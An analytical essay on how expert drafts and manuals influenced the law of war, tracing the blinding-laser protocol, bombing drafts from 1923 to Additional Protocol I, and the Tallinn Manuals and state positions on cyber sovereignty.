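Twelve states spoke in favour of a protocol in August 1994, before the ICRC had printed its brochure. Twenty-five supported one by January 1995, before Norinco's leaflet, the Human Rights Watch report or Perry's announcement. The most likely reasons are the ICRC's published evidence and Sweden's lobbying. Sweden had made similar proposals since 1973 and failed each time, and the main thing its diplomats gained between 1988 and 1994 was a body of findings from doctors, engineers and officers. This fits Haas's argument that governments often do not know their interests on a technical subject until specialists explain it. But the Cold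 War had also ended, the landmine crisis had led to a conference where states could raise lasers, and states with no laser programme gave up little by supporting a protocol.

Under the consensus rule, a majority could not adopt anything while the United States objected. The campaigners deserve much of the credit for the change in the American position. Doswald-Beck, who might have been expected to favour the ICRC's role, writes that the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and further ICRC contacts prompted the Pentagon's review, and she calls the three politicians' interest another major factor. The review determined whether there would be a treaty in 1995 and what Article 1 would say. However, American officials were responding to a negotiation that they had tried to prevent and that Sweden and the ICRC had started.

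Crootof, who argues that the ban is a poor model for autonomous weapons, thinks it succeeded because states gave up so little. Armies could keep their rangefinders and dazzlers, and other weapons could do what blinding lasers did about as well. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, written for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, also judged their military usefulness limited, as did Human Rights Watch after interviewing people who worked on the American programmes. The US Army evidently disagreed, since it planned to buy about 2,500 rifle-mounted systems at $85,000 to $100,000 each. It became clear how few senior officers would defend the weapon only when they were consulted for Perry's review. Low military value therefore explains well why the Pentagon gave way under pressure, but not why there was pressure, or why governments negotiated a treaty on this weapon when they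 could simply have declined to buy it.

Without the ICRC's meetings, Sweden would probably still have raised lasers again in 1994, but it would have had few arguments to answer officials who believed that blinding was kinder than killing. A protocol in 1994 or 1995 would have been much less likely.

The landmine talks at the same conference are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Mostly the same delegations attended, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch lobbied them, and the public cared far more about mines than about lasers. But armies already stockpiled mines and relied on them, and the Vienna session ended without agreement. When governments revised the landmine rules in May 1996, they still allowed undetectable mines for a transition period of up to about a decade.

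## Bombing from the air: expert drafts that states left aside

No army depended on blinding lasers when governments banned them, but by the 1920s Britain's air force expected to use bombers against an enemy's factories and morale. Over the next four decades, lawyers, doctors and officers produced four drafts to restrain such bombing. Governments turned none of them into a treaty, but much of their content is now law because governments adopted similar rules in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

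The drafters started from a rule in the 1907 Hague Regulations that forbade attacks on undefended towns. The rule suited armies that had to march up to a town to take it. Once aircraft could fly over the front, planners could argue that every town behind enemy lines was defended, because an enemy army stood in front of it.

### The Hague Rules of 1923

Governments asked for the earliest draft. The Washington disarmament conference of 1922 called for a commission on the law of air warfare, and that December the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands sent lawyers and military experts to The Hague. The American jurist John Bassett Moore presided. The Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923) also covered air warfare, in a separate part.

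Article 22 banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians. Article 24 allowed bombing only against a military objective, defined as something whose destruction would give the attacker "an obvious military advantage", and only if it was on a list: troops, military works and depots, major arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Away from the fighting on land, crews could not attack such a target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, they could bomb a town if they had good reason to think that enough troops had gathered there to justify the danger to civilians.

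None of the six governments took the rules further. Benvenisti (2022) writes in *The Birth and Life of the Definition of Military Objectives* that critics thought them impractical and too strict, though he disagrees that they were too strict. Air force doctrine was a bigger problem. In May 1928 Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, wrote that his bombers would attack anything that helped to destroy the enemy's means of resistance and to lower "his determination to fight". No list of military targets could accommodate that aim, and German thinking was similar.

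The draft failed because the main Western air powers, which had commissioned it and helped to write it, did not want to be bound by it. Some commentators have blamed the lawyers' idealism, but military officers also sat on the commission.

### Towns out of bounds

The next attempt began in 1933, when the International Committee of Military Medicine and Pharmacy, a body of army medical officers, decided that civilians needed better protection. In February 1934 a group of doctors and lawyers met in Monaco to draft a convention. The Commission of doctors and jurists' *First draft Convention adopted in Monaco* (1934) required that the civil population be "left out of any form of hostilities". A government could designate an undefended town with no military objectives as a "security town", which foreign inspectors would monitor and the enemy could not attack. This protection covered everyone in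 the town, whatever their age or job. If the enemy objected to the choice of town, an international court would decide in peacetime and a committee of non-belligerent states in wartime. In large cities, the effects of an attack could not extend more than 500 metres beyond the target.

The Belgian government received the draft so that it could call a diplomatic conference, but none took place. The historian Boyd van Dijk attributes this to weak support from other states, rising international tension, and opposition from Dutch officials, who regarded the laws of war as their own responsibility.

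Albert de La Pradelle, a French lawyer who had worked on the 1923 rules and the Monaco draft, then took the idea to the International Law Association (ILA). He chaired the committee that produced its *Draft Convention for the Protection of Civilian Populations* (1938), which went before the ILA's Amsterdam conference that September. Its articles on bombing broadly followed the 1923 rules, and others banned chemical, incendiary and bacterial weapons. The main provision new to the ILA was the safety zone, a camp or undefended town that a state could declare immune from attack.

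The lawyers admitted far fewer people to their safety zones than the doctors had. Only people over 60 or under 15, the infirm, and pregnant or nursing mothers could live there, along with a small staff. Zones had to be circular and marked for aircraft, and nothing could leave them for sale or use elsewhere during the war. The committee reasoned that governments would accept the scheme more readily if it protected only people whose deaths could bring no military gain. De La Pradelle himself disliked the restriction and preferred the Monaco version. The committee did not specify how far a zone had to be from any defended place, writing the minimum distance as "x" kilometres.

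The objections came from inside the ILA, before any government had to respond. Its council had discouraged discussion of the subject. Some members feared that rules for war would undermine the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states had renounced war as an instrument of policy. (The draft's preamble has every party declare that it would fight only as a victim of aggression or in a victim's aid.) Some thought that no law could control war, while others wanted the text to cover economic warfare too. The conference approved only the general idea, "without committing itself" to any detailed provision, and nobody promoted the draft among governments.

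That same month the League of Nations Assembly adopted a resolution on bombing, which Britain had proposed. In March 1939, six months before Britain went to war, a minister told the Commons that under the resolution it was illegal to bomb civilians deliberately, airmen could aim only at identifiable military objectives, and they must not bomb nearby civilians through negligence (Hansard, 1939). These principles are close to the 1923 rules, and the drafters' ideas had plausibly reached ministers by then. But the resolution did not define a military objective, which was the hard part. An MP asked when it would take effect, and the minister replied that the whole question was under consideration.

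### From the drafts to the 1949 convention

Landefeld (2025), in *Inter-war interactions in the development of the protection of civilians*, argues that some weaknesses of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians, go back to the drafters of the 1920s and 1930s. Lawyers usually describe the convention as the ICRC's response to the Second World War, but she traces its history further back, using the ICRC's archives and the records of the other bodies.

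One weakness of the convention concerns whom it protects. During the First World War, governments had interned many people simply because they were enemy nationals. The ICRC set up a commission on civilians in the early 1920s, and its members found that international law did not recognise the civilian. They wrote to several learned bodies for help, including the Institute of International Law. The ILA responded quickly, adopting draft rules in 1924 on "civilian prisoners of war", meaning interned enemy nationals.

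The ICRC narrowed its own plans over the same period. In 1921 it had planned to cover deportees, evacuees and refugees as well as internees. Landefeld shows that the commission gradually confined itself to people in enemy hands, and chiefly to internment. In 1931 the ICRC's president, Edmond Boissier, suggested starting instead from the rights of non-combatants in general, but his colleagues did not adopt the idea. They were borrowing from the rules on captured soldiers, as the ILA had done. They were also worried about governments, because the French were hostile and the ICRC feared that pressing the case of civilians would endanger its convention on prisoners of war, which states adopted in 1929. The draft that the Red Cross conference approved in Tokyo in 1934 therefore dealt mainly with enemy nationals. Article 4 of the 1949 convention still reserves most of its protection for people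 in the hands of a foreign power, although the Second World War had shown what governments could do to their own citizens.

The ICRC also narrowed the plan for safety zones. The Tokyo conference had discussed the Monaco draft as well, and the ICRC agreed to study it with experts. It then dropped civilians from the project, and its 1938 draft covered only hospital towns for wounded and sick soldiers. It feared that governments might refuse to protect soldiers' hospitals if the same proposal included civilians.

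The ICRC changed its mind after the war and set up safety zones for civilians in Jerusalem in 1948. But it offered governments its own 1938 text on hospital zones as the starting point for the new convention. Paul de La Pradelle, Albert's son, represented Monaco at the 1949 conference. He repeatedly drew attention to the Monaco draft, objected to limiting the zones to certain categories of people, and asked the conference to let the military doctors take part, all without success.

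Under Article 14 of the convention, governments "may" create hospital and safety zones for the wounded, sick and aged, children under fifteen, expectant mothers, and mothers of children under seven. Article 15 lets the warring sides agree on neutralised zones near the fighting for anyone who takes no part in it. The list in Article 14 is much closer to the ILA's than to Monaco's, including the age limit of fifteen, though Landefeld attributes this to the ICRC's traditional concern for the most vulnerable.

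Like Article 14, the ILA's draft left each state free to decide whether to create a zone. Under the draft, a zone declared in wartime that met the conditions became immune 48 hours after a neutral state had notified the governments at war. Governments kept the idea of zones but dropped this automatic immunity, so under Article 14 the enemy has to agree to recognise a zone.

Landefeld's evidence of continuity is good. The Tokyo text served as a working draft after the war, and members of the old civilian commission advised the ICRC's new drafting team. It is harder to show that broader drafts would have led to a broader treaty. Some delegations in 1949 did propose to protect more people, and others refused because they wanted to limit their obligations. Landefeld accepts this and attributes the convention's lack of rules on bombing chiefly to the great powers, not the experts. Britain and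 the United States had bombed cities on a huge scale and would not accept limits on air power. The narrow drafts probably made it easier for governments to settle for a narrow treaty, but governments had their own reasons for wanting one.

### New Delhi, 1957

The ICRC returned to the subject of bombing in 1954, when the governing board of the league of national Red Cross societies asked it to propose ways of protecting civilians from atomic, chemical and bacteriological warfare. It consulted experts, circulated a draft in 1955 and softened it the next year. The resulting *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1956) would have confined attacks to military objectives and forbidden commanders to treat a district containing several scattered targets as a single target. Commanders would also have had to call off an attack if the expected civilian losses were disproportionate to the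 military gain. The draft ran into trouble over Article 14, which prohibited weapons whose harmful effects, including radioactive ones, could spread beyond the control of the people using them.

Governments and Red Cross societies debated the text at their conference in New Delhi in October and November 1957. Frédéric Siordet, the ICRC's vice-president, asked them only to endorse its principles. He said the ICRC had chosen not to list forbidden weapons because it wanted rules that would hold for any weapon, including those not yet invented. Sixty-two delegates from 47 countries spoke, and the ICRC's *Final Record Concerning the Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1958) shows objections from both sides of the Cold War.

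The Soviet Union, its allies and China thought Article 14 too weak. The Soviet delegate called it a step backwards from the 1955 version, and the bloc wanted an express ban on nuclear weapons. Western speakers objected that the draft went too far. Alfred Gruenther, who had retired as NATO's supreme commander to run the American Red Cross, pointed out that Articles 8, 9, 10 and 14 together amounted to a virtual ban on atomic weapons. He did not want the Red Cross to take sides on a question that already divided governments. André François-Poncet of the French Red Cross was more candid about strategy, warning that an unconditional ban would weaken some countries and strengthen others that were far superior in conventional weapons.

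Other objections had nothing to do with the bomb. A Dutch general said that the draft would outlaw naval blockades, which most governments would never accept. Colonel Draper, for the British government, found legal defects and warned that forcing rules on deeply divided states could undo what they had already agreed. Drafters could have dealt with these serious objections, but no wording of Article 14 could have satisfied both Moscow and Washington.

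Emil Sandström of the Swedish Red Cross proposed simply sending the draft to governments, and the British and American delegates backed him. Delegates who otherwise disagreed could support this, and the conference voted unanimously to forward the draft, the record of the debate and all the amendments "to the Governments for their consideration". Hardly any government replied, and the ICRC put the project aside for about a decade.

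### Edinburgh and the definition of a target

The 1956 draft also had a technical weakness. It identified military objectives by categories "generally acknowledged to be of military importance", listed in an annex that experts would have to revise at least every ten years. The Institute of International Law, which had avoided the laws of war between 1919 and 1939, produced a better text.

Its rapporteur was Friedrich August von der Heydte, a West German law professor who had joined the Nazi party in 1933 and commanded paratroopers during the war. Benvenisti argues that Heydte's main concern was guerrilla warfare, which he saw as a communist threat to Western Europe. Regular armies with accurate weapons could obey a clear rule on targets, but guerrillas often could not. Heydte expected the rule to brand many guerrillas as criminals while leaving their hideouts open to attack.

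His report replaced the list with a test. An object was a military objective if by its nature, purpose or use it made an effective contribution to military action, or had a generally recognised military significance, such that destroying it in the actual circumstances would bring a "substantial, specific and immediate" military advantage. The Institute of International Law's *The Distinction between Military Objectives and Non-Military Objectives in General* (1969) passed at Edinburgh by 60 votes to one, with two abstentions. The Institute's membership was still overwhelmingly Western. Paul Ruegger, a member who had been president of the ICRC, had the resolution sent to Geneva at once, in time for the Red Cross conference in Istanbul that month. The ICRC used the definition in its preparations for a new treaty.

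When Senator Edward Kennedy asked the Pentagon whether it accepted the Edinburgh resolution as a statement of the law, its lawyers criticised only the requirement that the military advantage be "immediate". The ICRC later replaced all three of the resolution's adjectives for the advantage, including "immediate", with "definite".

### How much of the 1977 text is old?

Governments negotiated Additional Protocol I in Geneva between 1974 and 1977. Most of its main rules on attacks, in Articles 48 to 58, have counterparts in the earlier texts.

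| Protocol I | Rule | Earlier expert text |
|---|---|---|
| Arts 48 and 51 | Attack only military objectives, never civilians as such; no terror attacks | 1923, 1934, 1938 and 1956 drafts, in varying forms |
| Art. 49 | "Attacks" include violence in defence as well as offence | 1956 draft, almost word for word |
| Art. 50 | Civilians are, broadly, everyone outside the armed forces | Monaco draft; 1956 draft |
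| Art. 51(5) | No area bombing of separate targets; no excessive civilian harm | 1956 draft |
| Art. 52 | Definition of a military objective | 1923 and 1956 drafts; Edinburgh report |
| Art. 53 | Protection of monuments and places of worship | 1923 rules, more weakly |
| Arts 54 and 55 | No starvation of civilians; protection of the environment | None |
| Art. 56 | Special protection for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | 1956 draft, which only invited states to agree on it |
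| Arts 57 and 58 | Precautions by attackers and defenders | 1956 draft |

Article 49 is the best evidence of copying. It counts defensive actions as "attacks", as the 1956 draft had, and few people would independently choose to use the word that way. Article 52 seems to combine several earlier texts. "Total or partial destruction" had been in the definition since 1923, "in the circumstances ruling at the time" matches the ICRC's 1956 wording, and the test of an effective contribution to military action comes from Edinburgh. The original texts of 1956 and 1969 are in French, so translation may explain some of the similarity in English. But the ICRC prepared both the 1956 draft and the draft that governments negotiated from in the 1970s, which makes coincidence very unlikely.

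Newly independent states had a strong voice at the Geneva conference, and some liberation movements attended. They accepted Heydte's definition but added rules that mainly restricted regular armies. Under these rules, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so an army could not lawfully target a guerrilla's sympathisers, which Heydte had wanted to allow.

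Governments would probably have negotiated some protection for civilians without the experts' old drafts. American bombing in Vietnam had made civilian deaths a political issue in the West, and in 1968 the UN General Assembly affirmed that armies must distinguish between fighters and civilians. But without the drafts, the treaty would have been much less likely to contain these particular rules on precautions, area bombing and targets.

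Governments could accept in 1977 what they had ignored twenty years earlier partly because the ICRC told them that its new drafts were not meant to deal with nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States declared on signing that the new rules did not affect the use of those weapons. Like Article 14 of the earlier draft, Article 51 forbids methods of attack whose effects cannot be limited, but it does not mention radioactivity.

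The forum had also changed. The Monaco draft never got its diplomatic conference, the ILA had no access to one, and the New Delhi meeting could pass resolutions but not adopt a treaty. In the 1970s the Swiss government convened a conference with that power, and delegates could outvote a reluctant state if consensus failed. Such a forum would not have saved the 1923 rules, since the governments concerned were already represented and did not want them. Bombers were no less important to the major powers by 1977, but the Protocol left air forces free to bomb if a commander could identify a definite military advantage and keep civilian losses from being excessive in relation to it. The United States has still never ratified the Protocol, though its stated objections were mostly to the treatment of guerrillas, not to the rules on targets.

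## Cyber operations: can experts settle the law without a treaty?

No treaty sets out what one government may do to another's computers, so governments have nothing to join or decline, as they did with Additional Protocol I. The existing cybercrime treaties deal with offenders. Since 2009, experts have instead tried to set out how rules that already bind states, such as the ban on using force, apply to computer networks. Governments then accept, amend or ignore their conclusions.

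This route needs no diplomatic conference, so no delegation can block the text. If the drafters have read existing law correctly, the law they describe already binds states. But on a new technology, whether they have read it correctly depends partly on what governments say afterwards, and governments are free to say nothing. Those that do respond usually publish a national position, which explains how they think international law applies to cyber operations. Such positions make a government's views clearer at home and abroad, according to *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

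### How experts wrote the Tallinn Manuals

In spring 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers overwhelmed the websites of its banks, newspapers and ministries. A group of NATO members set up the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn the next year. The centre then invited about twenty lawyers and technical specialists, led by Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, to write a manual on cyber warfare. They modelled it on the San Remo Manual on naval war. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, names the Estonian attacks as one reason for the project.

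The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, had 95 rules, mostly on the gravest cyber operations, those that amount to a use of force or occur in armed conflict. Governments deal far more often with smaller incidents, so the second edition, published in 2017, added the law that applies in peacetime and grew to 154 rules. Nineteen experts wrote the second edition, and the CCDCOE stresses that it gives only their views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state.

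Every numbered rule needed the agreement of all the experts, as CESCUBE's *Revisiting Tallinn Manual 2.0 and Cyber Governance* explains, and was supposed to state the law as it is. Disagreements went into the commentary, which reports majority and minority views without naming who held them. For instance, only some of the first group thought that Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, was serious enough to count as an "armed attack", which would have entitled Iran to use force in self-defence. Another dispute arose from the definition of a military objective that the Institute of International Law had worked on at Edinburgh. The law protects civilian "objects" from attack, and most experts thought that computer data is not an object. A minority answered that on this reading an army could lawfully delete a country's tax or social security records.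 Governments have since split too, with France treating civilian data as protected and Israel disagreeing.

Unanimity gave the rules authority but also made them general. Twenty lawyers can easily agree that states must not violate one another's sovereignty when they can still disagree in the commentary about what counts as a violation.

The first group came mostly from NATO countries and their partners, and critics in Russia and China treated the book as a NATO text. For the second edition, Schmitt added lawyers from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus. The Dutch foreign ministry also held meetings in The Hague where delegations from over fifty governments and international organisations could comment on drafts. Sivakumaran argued that governments accept a text more readily after this kind of consultation, and the Dutch government later endorsed one of the manual's most disputed rules.

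A manual of existing law goes out of date. Boer points out in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* that the first Tallinn Manual stated the law as of June 2012. Lowe's 2023 report for the Institute of International Law, *The Applicability of International Law to Cyber Activities*, says that the CCDCOE began work on a third edition in 2021 and planned to take five years. When the University of Reading announced the project, Schmitt said one reason for it was that states were now "taking stands" on the law through their statements and conduct. The CCDCOE also opened an online tool through which experts anywhere could propose changes in the light of state practice. The third edition will partly report how governments reacted to the second. The five years are nearly up, and the 2017 edition is still in use.

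### Is breaching sovereignty unlawful in itself?

Rule 4 of the 2017 manual forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The commentary gives two tests for a violation: the operation's effect on the target's territory, and whether it interfered with or took over "inherently governmental functions" such as elections, tax collection or law enforcement.

Suppose one state's agents, working remotely, carry out four operations in another country. Under the manual's approach, wiping the tax office's records breaks Rule 4 even though nothing is physically damaged, because collecting taxes is a governmental function. Shutting down a steel plant until engineers replace damaged parts also breaks it, because the loss of function is close to physical damage. Copying files from the foreign ministry is espionage, which the experts did not consider unlawful in itself. They could not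 agree on whether knocking a retailer's website offline for a day breaks the rule.

If a cyber operation is unlawful, the victim state can demand reparation and take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts allowed as a way to make the offender stop. If the operation is only unfriendly, the victim is limited to lawful responses such as expelling diplomats.

In May 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the UK's attorney general, rejected the rule. He accepted sovereignty as a fundamental principle but said that no separate ban on cyber activity followed from it. The British government repeated this in the UN's (2021) collection of national positions, adding that a prohibition must be clearly established in custom or treaty. On the British view, an operation below the level of force is unlawful mainly when it amounts to intervention, or coercing a state on matters it is entitled to decide for itself.

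Supporters of the rule can cite the International Court of Justice. In 1949 it held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when the Royal Navy swept mines in Albanian waters without permission, and it did not need to find that Britain had coerced anyone. In 1986 it made a similar finding about American flights over Nicaragua.

These cases concerned ships and aircraft that were physically present. Gary Corn, then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former Pentagon lawyer, argued in 2017 that states apply sovereignty differently in different domains. An aircraft needs permission to cross a country but a satellite passing above it does not, so one cannot deduce the rule for computer networks from the general idea of sovereignty. States also break into one another's networks constantly, and the victims seldom call this illegal.

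The disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. If a general rule against violating sovereignty already exists, it covers computers unless states have made an exception, and nobody needs to show practice specific to cyber operations. If sovereignty is only a principle from which narrower rules derive, those who assert a cyber rule must show that states follow it as law. That would have been difficult in 2019, when Chatham House, the London research institute, looked to custom for most of the law in this field but found publicly available state practice "currently sparse" and called its own conclusions cautious.

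| Position | Is a breach unlawful in itself? | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn Manual, 2017 | Yes | Physical damage, some loss of function, interference with governmental functions; experts split on lesser effects |
| UK, 2018 and 2021 | No | Intervention, force and other established rules |
| Netherlands, 2019 | Yes | Generally endorses the manual's Rule 4 |
| France, 2019 | Yes | Any state cyberattack on French systems, or digital effects on French territory |
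| New Zealand, 2020 | Yes | Exact limits await more state practice |
| Germany, 2021 | Yes | Physical or functional effects above a minimum |
| United States, 2021 | Left open | Remote operations are not automatically unlawful, but some could be |
| African Union, 2024 | Yes | Any unauthorised access by a state to systems on another's territory |

No other government has rejected the rule as flatly as Britain. But the practical gap is narrower than the table suggests, because in 2022 a later British attorney general took a broad view of coercion, which could cover disrupting a country's energy supply, medical care, economic stability or elections. Britain would therefore call many operations intervention that Germany would call a breach of sovereignty. The gap between the African Union and the United States is wider. Under the African Union's text, a state breaks international law whenever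 it hacks a foreign ministry to read its mail.

Britain was well represented among the drafters, but its government rejected the rule, while African governments went further than the manual. This does not fit the prediction that resistance would come from states whose lawyers had no part in the drafting.

### Counting the replies

As of January 2022, 23 states had published positions, according to a CCDCOE list reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *International Cyber Law in Practice* (2022). Only two of them, the United States and Britain, had published anything before 2019. Late in the 2021–25 UN talks on digital security, the chair counted 32 states and two regional groupings, according to Digital Watch. Thailand and South Korea issued positions shortly before the last session in July 2025, and New Zealand, which first published one in 2020, issued a new one, according to CADE's *Three nations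 outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025).

The two groupings are the African Union and the EU. The African Union issued its Common African Position in January 2024, as EU Cyber Direct's *How African states can promote the Common African Position* notes. In the text itself, the African Union calls the position a "non-exhaustive contribution" that may evolve, and encourages its members to publish their own statements. EU governments agreed on their common understanding later that year.

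In July 2026 the EU told a UN meeting that over 100 states had now published their views, individually or collectively (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026). The African Union has 55 members and the EU 27, so these two documents alone account for 82 states, most of which had no national position at the time of the UN chair's count. A government that joins a regional text is still making a legal statement, but it gives weaker evidence of a considered view than one whose foreign ministry has worked through the question of thresholds itself.

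Some of the replies also share a source. The *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* takes officials through the rules they might address and includes a checklist. CCDCOE produced it with the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries and the University of Exeter, with support from the African Union and others. The centre that convened the manuals' experts is therefore helping governments write the positions that lawyers will use to judge whether the manuals were right. This is not improper, and small foreign ministries need the help, but it makes similar wording in different positions weaker evidence that states reached the same view independently.

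### What states did when someone attacked them

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, were the first to test the manuals thoroughly against state conduct. They compared the manuals' rules with the behaviour of the states involved in eleven cyber operations that took place after the 2013 edition. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and that governments showed uneven interest in making the law more certain. They described states as treating international law as optional in this field, choosing case by case between legal and non-legal responses and adjusting how far they enforced the rules. They also expected that the need to respond jointly to attacks might make governments more favourable to the manuals.

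Eleven incidents are a small sample, and probably a skewed one, because governments choose which attacks to make public. But the pattern was easy to see. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which Washington blamed on North Korea, President Obama called it "cyber vandalism", a term with no legal meaning. When Britain blamed Russia in February 2018 for NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine around the world, a minister spoke of Russia's "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". Three months later Wright denied that such disregard was unlawful in itself.

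*On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, Mačák's reply to the study, opens with another example: press reports that US Cyber Command had targeted individual Russian hackers to protect the 2018 midterm elections. Mačák blames the shortage of law on a strategic dilemma inherent in cyber operations, and therefore thinks private initiatives such as the manuals have a critical role.

Since 2018 states have changed what they publish more than how they respond to attacks. About thirty governments have taken positions they had not taken when Efrony and Shany wrote, and groups of allies now often name an attacker together, which bears out part of their forecast. In their accusations, states still tend to cite "norms" or "unacceptable behaviour" rather than a particular rule of law. In September 2022 Albania blamed Iran for an attack on its government's systems and broke off diplomatic relations. That was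 a severe response, but any state may break off relations at any time, so Albania did not need to show that Iran had acted unlawfully.

### Shorter statements, and a commission that went quiet

Other lawyers have tried to avoid the manuals' hardest disputes. In May 2020, when hackers were attacking hospitals that treated Covid-19 patients, more than a hundred international lawyers signed a one-page statement drawn up at Oxford. Its central claim was that international law prohibits state cyber operations with serious adverse consequences for essential medical services abroad. The signatories did not have to agree on whether such an operation violates sovereignty, amounts to intervention or breaks some other rule, so a British government lawyer and a French one could both accept the statement.

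The organisers, known as the Oxford Process, later issued statements on vaccine research, elections, information operations and ransomware. The Oxford Process (2022) collected them in a compendium funded by Microsoft and the Japanese government. The compendium has no statement on the security of software suppliers, only a workshop report and several background papers, mostly about espionage and the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which intruders reached US government departments through a software update. States have said less about the law on spying than on any other subject, so the lawyers had little to work from.

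*Drawing the Cyber Baseline*, by Akande, Coco and Dias, three lawyers connected with Oxford, describes wide and growing support among states for applying existing law to cyberspace. Akande was elected to the International Law Commission while the work was under way, another example of overlap between private and official bodies.

The Institute of International Law also took up the subject but has so far produced nothing. Its Bureau set up a commission in February 2022 with Vaughan Lowe, a British barrister and former Oxford professor, as rapporteur. The fourteen other members included lawyers from China, Russia and the United States. Lowe asked them whether states could regulate the internet through the usual rules on territory and nationality, and whether they should aim for a treaty or non-binding principles.

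The members mostly agreed on restraint. Lowe reported that they did not want to draft rules for particular cyber activities or to assume that existing law was inadequate. He wrote that the wisest conclusion in some or even all areas might be that the time for identifying principles was "not yet ripe".

Lowe proposed to begin with a more basic problem, which he illustrated with an imaginary virus. A lone individual in one country emails it to thousands of addresses taken from a server in a second. Equipment made by companies in a third country forwards it automatically, using software from a fourth, and a month later hospital computers around the world lose their data. Lowe asked which states may prosecute and which, if any, are responsible. The answer might depend on how one pictures the traffic. If the message is like a branch drifting down an international river, it passes through each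 country in turn. If it is like a ball pushed into one end of a full pipe, which forces a different ball out of the other end, it is hard to say that anything travelled through the countries in between. He thought lawyers might have to rethink what counts as an "act" when private companies control automated processes that nobody can fully predict or monitor.

The full Institute discussed the report in Angers on 29 August 2023 (Institut de Droit international, 2025), and the commission was still listed as current in April 2024. The preparatory volume for the next session, held in Rabat in August 2025, contains work by several other commissions but none by Lowe's (Institut de Droit international, 2025). In Rabat, the Institute neither debated cyber activities nor scheduled an update on them. As of May 2026, the commission was also missing from the Institut de Droit international's *Previous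 Commissions*, the list of those that have finished. It seems to have become inactive without being formally closed, and a resolution could not come before the next session in 2027.

The Institute did agree on some narrower questions about the internet. In 2019 its members adopted a resolution on online breaches of privacy, which dealt with issues such as which country's courts should hear a claim and whether other countries should enforce the judgment. Lowe's commission, by contrast, had a subject that he said lacked "obvious boundaries".

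### Agreement in Geneva, omission in New York

Texts on war had an advantage because the underlying rules were old and nearly every state had accepted them. Experts could often restate a rule by adding the word "digital". The 2023 recommendations in the ICRC casebook do this with a principle from the Hague Regulations, stating that warring parties' right to use digital means to harm the enemy "is not unlimited".

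Governments then endorsed part of this programme. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2023) circulated draft elements of a resolution on digital threats eleven months before its meeting in Geneva in October 2024. According to a background paper for delegates (International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, 2024), the text would recall the duty to respect and protect medical staff, units and vehicles, and to protect relief work. It would also welcome the ICRC's research into a "digital emblem", an electronic counterpart of the red cross on a hospital roof, which would show attackers that a computer system is off limits. The Conference adopted the resolution by consensus after a compromise in the drafting committee (Croix-Rouge de Belgique, 2025).

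The resolution is stronger evidence than any manual of what states accept, because governments took part in the decision. Nine months later, in July 2025, states at the UN left the resolution out of their final report on digital security. The EEAS complained about the omission in its statement.

*International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) traces in detail the UN talks that had been running, in various forms, since Russia put the subject before the General Assembly in 1998. A group of government experts agreed in 2013 that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of digital technology. Another group listed the main principles in 2015, and a third failed to agree in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how the law applies. In 2021 a group noted for the first time that humanitarian law applies in this field, but only in armed conflict. Russia,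 Cuba and Nicaragua have remained wary of going further on that point, usually arguing that rules for cyber war would legitimise it.

The wider division in the talks is over whether to have a treaty. The EU, Japan, Australia and others hold that existing law is enough, while Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan want new binding rules. Russia was asking for new international rules more than a decade before Western experts produced the first manual, so the manuals gave these governments something to object to but were not the reason for their policy. A third group, including Brazil and the Philippines, thinks that working out how existing law applies could lead to new rules later.

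After the failure of 2017, Delerue's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2018) suggested separating the legal questions from the political ones and sending the legal ones to the International Law Commission. States chose to keep discussing both together. They have replaced the temporary working groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026.

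States disagreed even about the mechanism's structure. According to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, Russia wanted a working group for each of the established topics, while the African Group and others wanted one devoted to a few of them, such as international law. States settled on two groups, neither specifically about law. Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that many delegations at the organisational meetings asked for discussions based on realistic scenarios. The Tallinn experts and Lowe worked in roughly this way. The mechanism decides by consensus, so states are more likely to use it to compare positions than to settle the question of sovereignty.

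### Has any of this become custom?

The most widely accepted proposition, that international law applies to cyber operations at all, owes little to the manuals. The US government had said so publicly in 2012, and the UN group reached the same conclusion within months of the first edition, which came out when most of the group's meetings were over. The proposition also creates no new rule, since it means only that the existing ones make no exception for computers.

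Sovereignty is the best candidate for a cyber rule that binds states without a treaty. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, published legal positions can count both as practice and as evidence of opinio juris, while secret conduct does not count until other states learn of it. This helps the rule's supporters, because states publish their positions and hide their intrusions. Most governments that have addressed the question say that a breach of sovereignty is unlawful, and they broadly agree about operations that cause physical damage or take over government functions. The rule against such operations is probably law for nearly all states, though mainly because they had already accepted it for ships, aircraft and agents on foreign soil. Britain objected early and openly, so it could argue that it is not bound.

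There is no customary rule below that core. France and the African Union treat almost any intrusion as a violation, Germany requires some minimum effect, and the United States will not state its position. The French and African Union view is hard to reconcile with the widespread hacking of foreign ministries, much of which is publicly known.

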